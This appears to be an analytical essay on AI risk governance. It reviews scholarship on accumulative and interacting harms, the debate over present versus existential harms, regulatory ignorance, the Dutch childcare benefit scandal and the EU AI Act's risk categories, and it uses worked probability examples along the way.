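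An invented example shows how small harms can combine. Suppose that reporters, election officials and courts each independently fail to stop one in ten false claims about an election result. The chance that a claim gets past all three is

0.1^3 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Suppose that over several years, AI-generated forgeries and other pressures raise each failure rate to three in ten. The chance becomes

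0.3^3 = 0.027

which is 27 times higher. If only one of the three had got worse, the chance would merely have tripled. Three assessors who each studied one institution, and assumed that the other two were as reliable as ever, would all miss most of the increase.

Kasirzadeh suggests combining risk assessment, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring to find the point at which damage becomes critical, but she leaves that work to others. She also compares the process to a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. Real frogs generally jump out, and societies can likewise repair their institutions, so the accumulative hypothesis needs an account of when damage outpaces repair. She argues well that slow harms interact, but her case that they could end in collapse is weaker.

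In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that sorting AI systems into fixed categories fails because harm can come from the way systems interact, even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of applicants and make their choices independently. Someone who applies to all ten has a chance of at least one interview of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of the same applicants. If they choose independently, an applicant has about an 89% chance of getting at least one interview. If all ten buy the same scoring software and it ranks applicants identically, each applicant gets either ten interviews or none, and the chance of getting any falls to 20%. The average is two interviews per applicant in both cases, and each employer still interviews 20%, so an inspector who examined one employer at a time would find no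 change.

Paz also expects companies to adapt to the rules. They may redesign a product to fit a lower category, or move the harmful part somewhere regulators don't look. This happens with other hazards. When customers and regulators turned against bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and till receipts, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which laboratory studies later found to have similar effects on hormones.

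Paz recommends mapping how people and systems affect one another, simulating a rule before adopting it and revising it afterwards, instead of using fixed categories. The argument is theoretical, and regulators can prevent some evasion while keeping categories. For example, the European Commission plans to assess two linked hiring programs as one system. But it has no similar solution for the ten employers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't depend on how many employers rely on the same product.

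### People harmed now and people harmed later

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, was asked about Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias. He told CNN that her concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Many of Gebru's colleagues consider the present harms more serious. They argue that faulty systems already send innocent people to jail and deny others benefits, while attention and money go to disasters that may never come.

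The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI risk management has drifted away from protecting the public. Even a well-run test of a model can't prevent harm by itself, because much depends on who uses the model and where. People outside the AI companies often know more about its users and settings than the companies do.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the stories that three camps tell about AI, using one text from each. They examined what each text says about the future, society, technology and people's power to change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and free markets in a manifesto. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, wants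 research to serve marginalised communities.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as largely settled unless people adopt one particular remedy. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide "off switch" for developing superintelligence, Andreessen's is innovation without interference, and DAIR's is resistance led by the communities affected. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather judge policies by their observed results.

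Three texts are a small sample, and the charge of determinism is partly unfair. A doctor who tells a smoker to quit or risk lung disease doesn't think the disease is inevitable, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build a technology. The study also can't show that worries about the future displace attention to present harms, because it compares texts and doesn't trace how their ideas reached governments, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge.

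In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested more directly whether attention to existential risk displaces concern about present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern.

Readers can worry about two kinds of harm at once more easily than legislatures can act on both. The EU has postponed its duties for hiring tools but can already fine developers of general-purpose models. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, so it doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination. Job applicants will still wait longer for protection. Companies can exclude harms more directly, as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion under its framework.

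People who prioritize catastrophe reply that present harms leave evidence, victims who can complain and a chance to correct the mistake, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, calls rare, high-impact harms from AI "algorithmic black swans" and argues that they are hard to predict because AI progress is. For example, larger models learned to translate languages and answer bar exam questions, and such abilities can appear without warning. Kolt adds that ethical and social harms can also appear suddenly, so unpredictability isn't a reason to care only about catastrophe.

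Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile the two camps, since reducing misinformation or surveillance now could also help prevent a collapse later. That is a good reason for them to cooperate, but the harm discrimination does to people is enough to justify action, whether or not it contributes to a collapse. If discrimination mattered only as a step towards collapse, a company's unfair treatment of a small minority might not count as a harm, even if it lasted for decades.

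### What nobody has looked for

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but it reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An overall figure can easily hide such a gap. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the photographs in a test, and the software is wrong for 35% of them and 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is

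(0.05 × 0.35) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 2.7%

so the company could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. The failures were there to find, but someone had to think of dividing the results by skin colour and sex together.

White and Lidskog (2021) argue in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* that regulators should treat ignorance as a normal part of every decision about AI. They use the term *non-knowledge* for efforts to understand what people don't know, so that this understanding can guide action. For example, a regulator who knows that nobody has tested a system on children can keep it out of schools until somebody does.

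White and Lidskog think research can reduce this ignorance but never remove it. Full testing before release would cost too much, new research raises new questions, and even developers often can't tell what a trained system has learned. They cite a student's program that seemed to recognise photographs of animals but had learned to look for blurred backgrounds, which photographers often use to make an animal stand out.

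White and Lidskog therefore recommend more research on how AI fails, advice from several disciplines, and measures to limit damage wherever people use AI. They also suggest leaving some problems unsolved. For instance, correcting bias in software that predicts crime may be a waste of effort if predictive policing doesn't work anyway.

This is wise but hard to apply, because a modest regulator could equally ban a system, test it on a small scale or wait. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from a similar view of ignorance but reaches a more permissive conclusion. She argues that risk management can't prevent harms nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would regulate specific uses and remedy harm when it occurs. That could work when an AI system overcharges customers, who can see the error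 and get a refund. It works less well for an applicant who never learns that software rejected her, and not at all for somebody a system has killed. Howell's approach is reasonable where victims can discover the harm and somebody can repair it. In other cases, limiting where people use the system is safer.

### Who fills in the categories?

Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, studied how people deal with AI risks at work. They spoke for about five hours in all with three employees of a medical device company, a security expert who worked on cars, and a policy expert who had worked for Britain's medical device regulator. (The "epistopics" of the title are topics of practical knowledge that other researchers can investigate further.)

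A security expert described a braking system with around 20 sensors, all using machine learning. The safety engineers who had to approve the brakes believed the vehicle contained no machine learning. A regulator explained that existing risk classes for medical devices had no clear place for automation. A system that waits for a doctor to approve its recommended treatment is very different from one that goes ahead unless the doctor objects, but the rules had only broad terms to distinguish them.

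A device company built software that sorted medical images and could return "I don't know". It could be extremely accurate if it sorted nine images in ten and left the rest to people. Some customers disliked having to check one in ten and wanted more automation, even though it would mean more mistakes. In effect, they were helping to decide how much error was tolerable, without patients being involved.

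A study of five people can't show how common any of these problems are. None of the five spoke as a patient or driver, and several other organisations would not discuss their AI risks on the record. Crabtree and colleagues reply that a small study can still reveal something new. Theirs did, by revealing that the engineers didn't know what was in the brakes, which a form with questions about biased data would have missed.

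Officials also have their own interests to protect. In 2006 Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell distinguished risks to society from risks to the institutions that manage them, such as lawsuits and public blame. No regulator can prevent every accident, and greater scrutiny makes its failures more visible. Officials therefore also start to manage the risks to themselves. An official definition of acceptable risk gives them a defence when something goes wrong.

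In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using software to score applications for childcare benefit. The software treated claimants as a risk to public money, so its score took no account of the harm to a wrongly accused family. A foreign nationality could raise the score. The same year, journalists reported that criminal gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded a tougher approach. In the wider scandal that followed, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned in January 2021.

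Fear of blame can help the public by making officials careful, but it does damage when the errors that embarrass an institution differ from the errors that hurt people most. For years, the Dutch tax authority would have faced worse headlines over another case of benefit fraud than over another innocent family in debt.

Fry argues that risk categories reproduce existing inequalities, because the people who write them decide whose harms matter. She gives the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly pictures of Black women. Speech recognition that fails on some accents can force people to change how they talk. It is hard to put a monetary value on such harms, and the software that causes them may fall into a risk category that carries few or no duties.

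Fry offers examples rather than a systematic comparison of whose harms the law ranks highest, and her claim is too broad for the EU's list. The list covers hiring, welfare, policing and migration, where poor people and minorities are most at risk from a bad decision. Fry's argument is more convincing when applied to public access to information. Providers must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. Migrants and suspects, who often have little political influence, therefore get less public information about the systems used to assess them.

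### Remedies, and the need to choose

A *rights impact assessment* is a review of whom a system could harm and which of their rights it might violate. In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University published one for the Dutch government that also covers why officials want an algorithm. This comes closer to Kaminski's question of whether to use the technology at all.

Article 27 of the AI Act will require a narrower assessment. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and companies that provide public services must describe the people affected, the likely harms and what they will do if those harms occur. Lenders that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health cover must do the same. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool doesn't have to do this, and the article doesn't oblige anyone to consult the people affected.

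An assessment can also leave the decision unchanged. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which Kaminski uses as the model for democratic oversight, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option. Publishing the study still helps, because opponents can use it in court or at an election.

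Public participation could bring in harms that experts overlook, but taking part takes time and money. Companies can pay staff to attend every meeting, an advantage that a night-shift cleaner rejected by a hiring tool doesn't have. DAIR addresses this by paying people who contribute to research, and governments could do the same for consultations. Participants also need some influence over the result. White and Lidskog recall that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger resigned from the EU's expert group on AI in 2019, complaining that industry had diluted the academic members' objections.

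In 2003, Sheila Jasanoff proposed "technologies of humility", ways of making decisions that take the limits of prediction seriously and focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Officials using this approach for the Dutch software would have had to ask what problem they were trying to solve, who would suffer most from a false accusation, who would gain and who would lose, and how they would discover a mistake. Asking who would suffer most could have exposed the danger to families without any estimate of probability. But these questions don't give an official a way to decide which of 500 systems to examine first.

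The best defence of risk categories is that regulators have to decide which harms to address first. Fry herself notes that they often have less time and money than their work requires. An authority that refuses to rank harms may end up responding to whoever complains most, which doesn't help people who don't know that software was used to assess them.

An authority can rank systems and still check whether its ranking is missing something. Suppose it spends most of its budget on high-risk systems but also inspects 100 low-risk ones chosen at random. If 3% of the low-risk systems are doing serious harm, the chance of finding at least one is

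1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

provided that inspectors recognise the harm when they see it. A test of overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found, so the people a system might harm should help decide what the inspectors look for.
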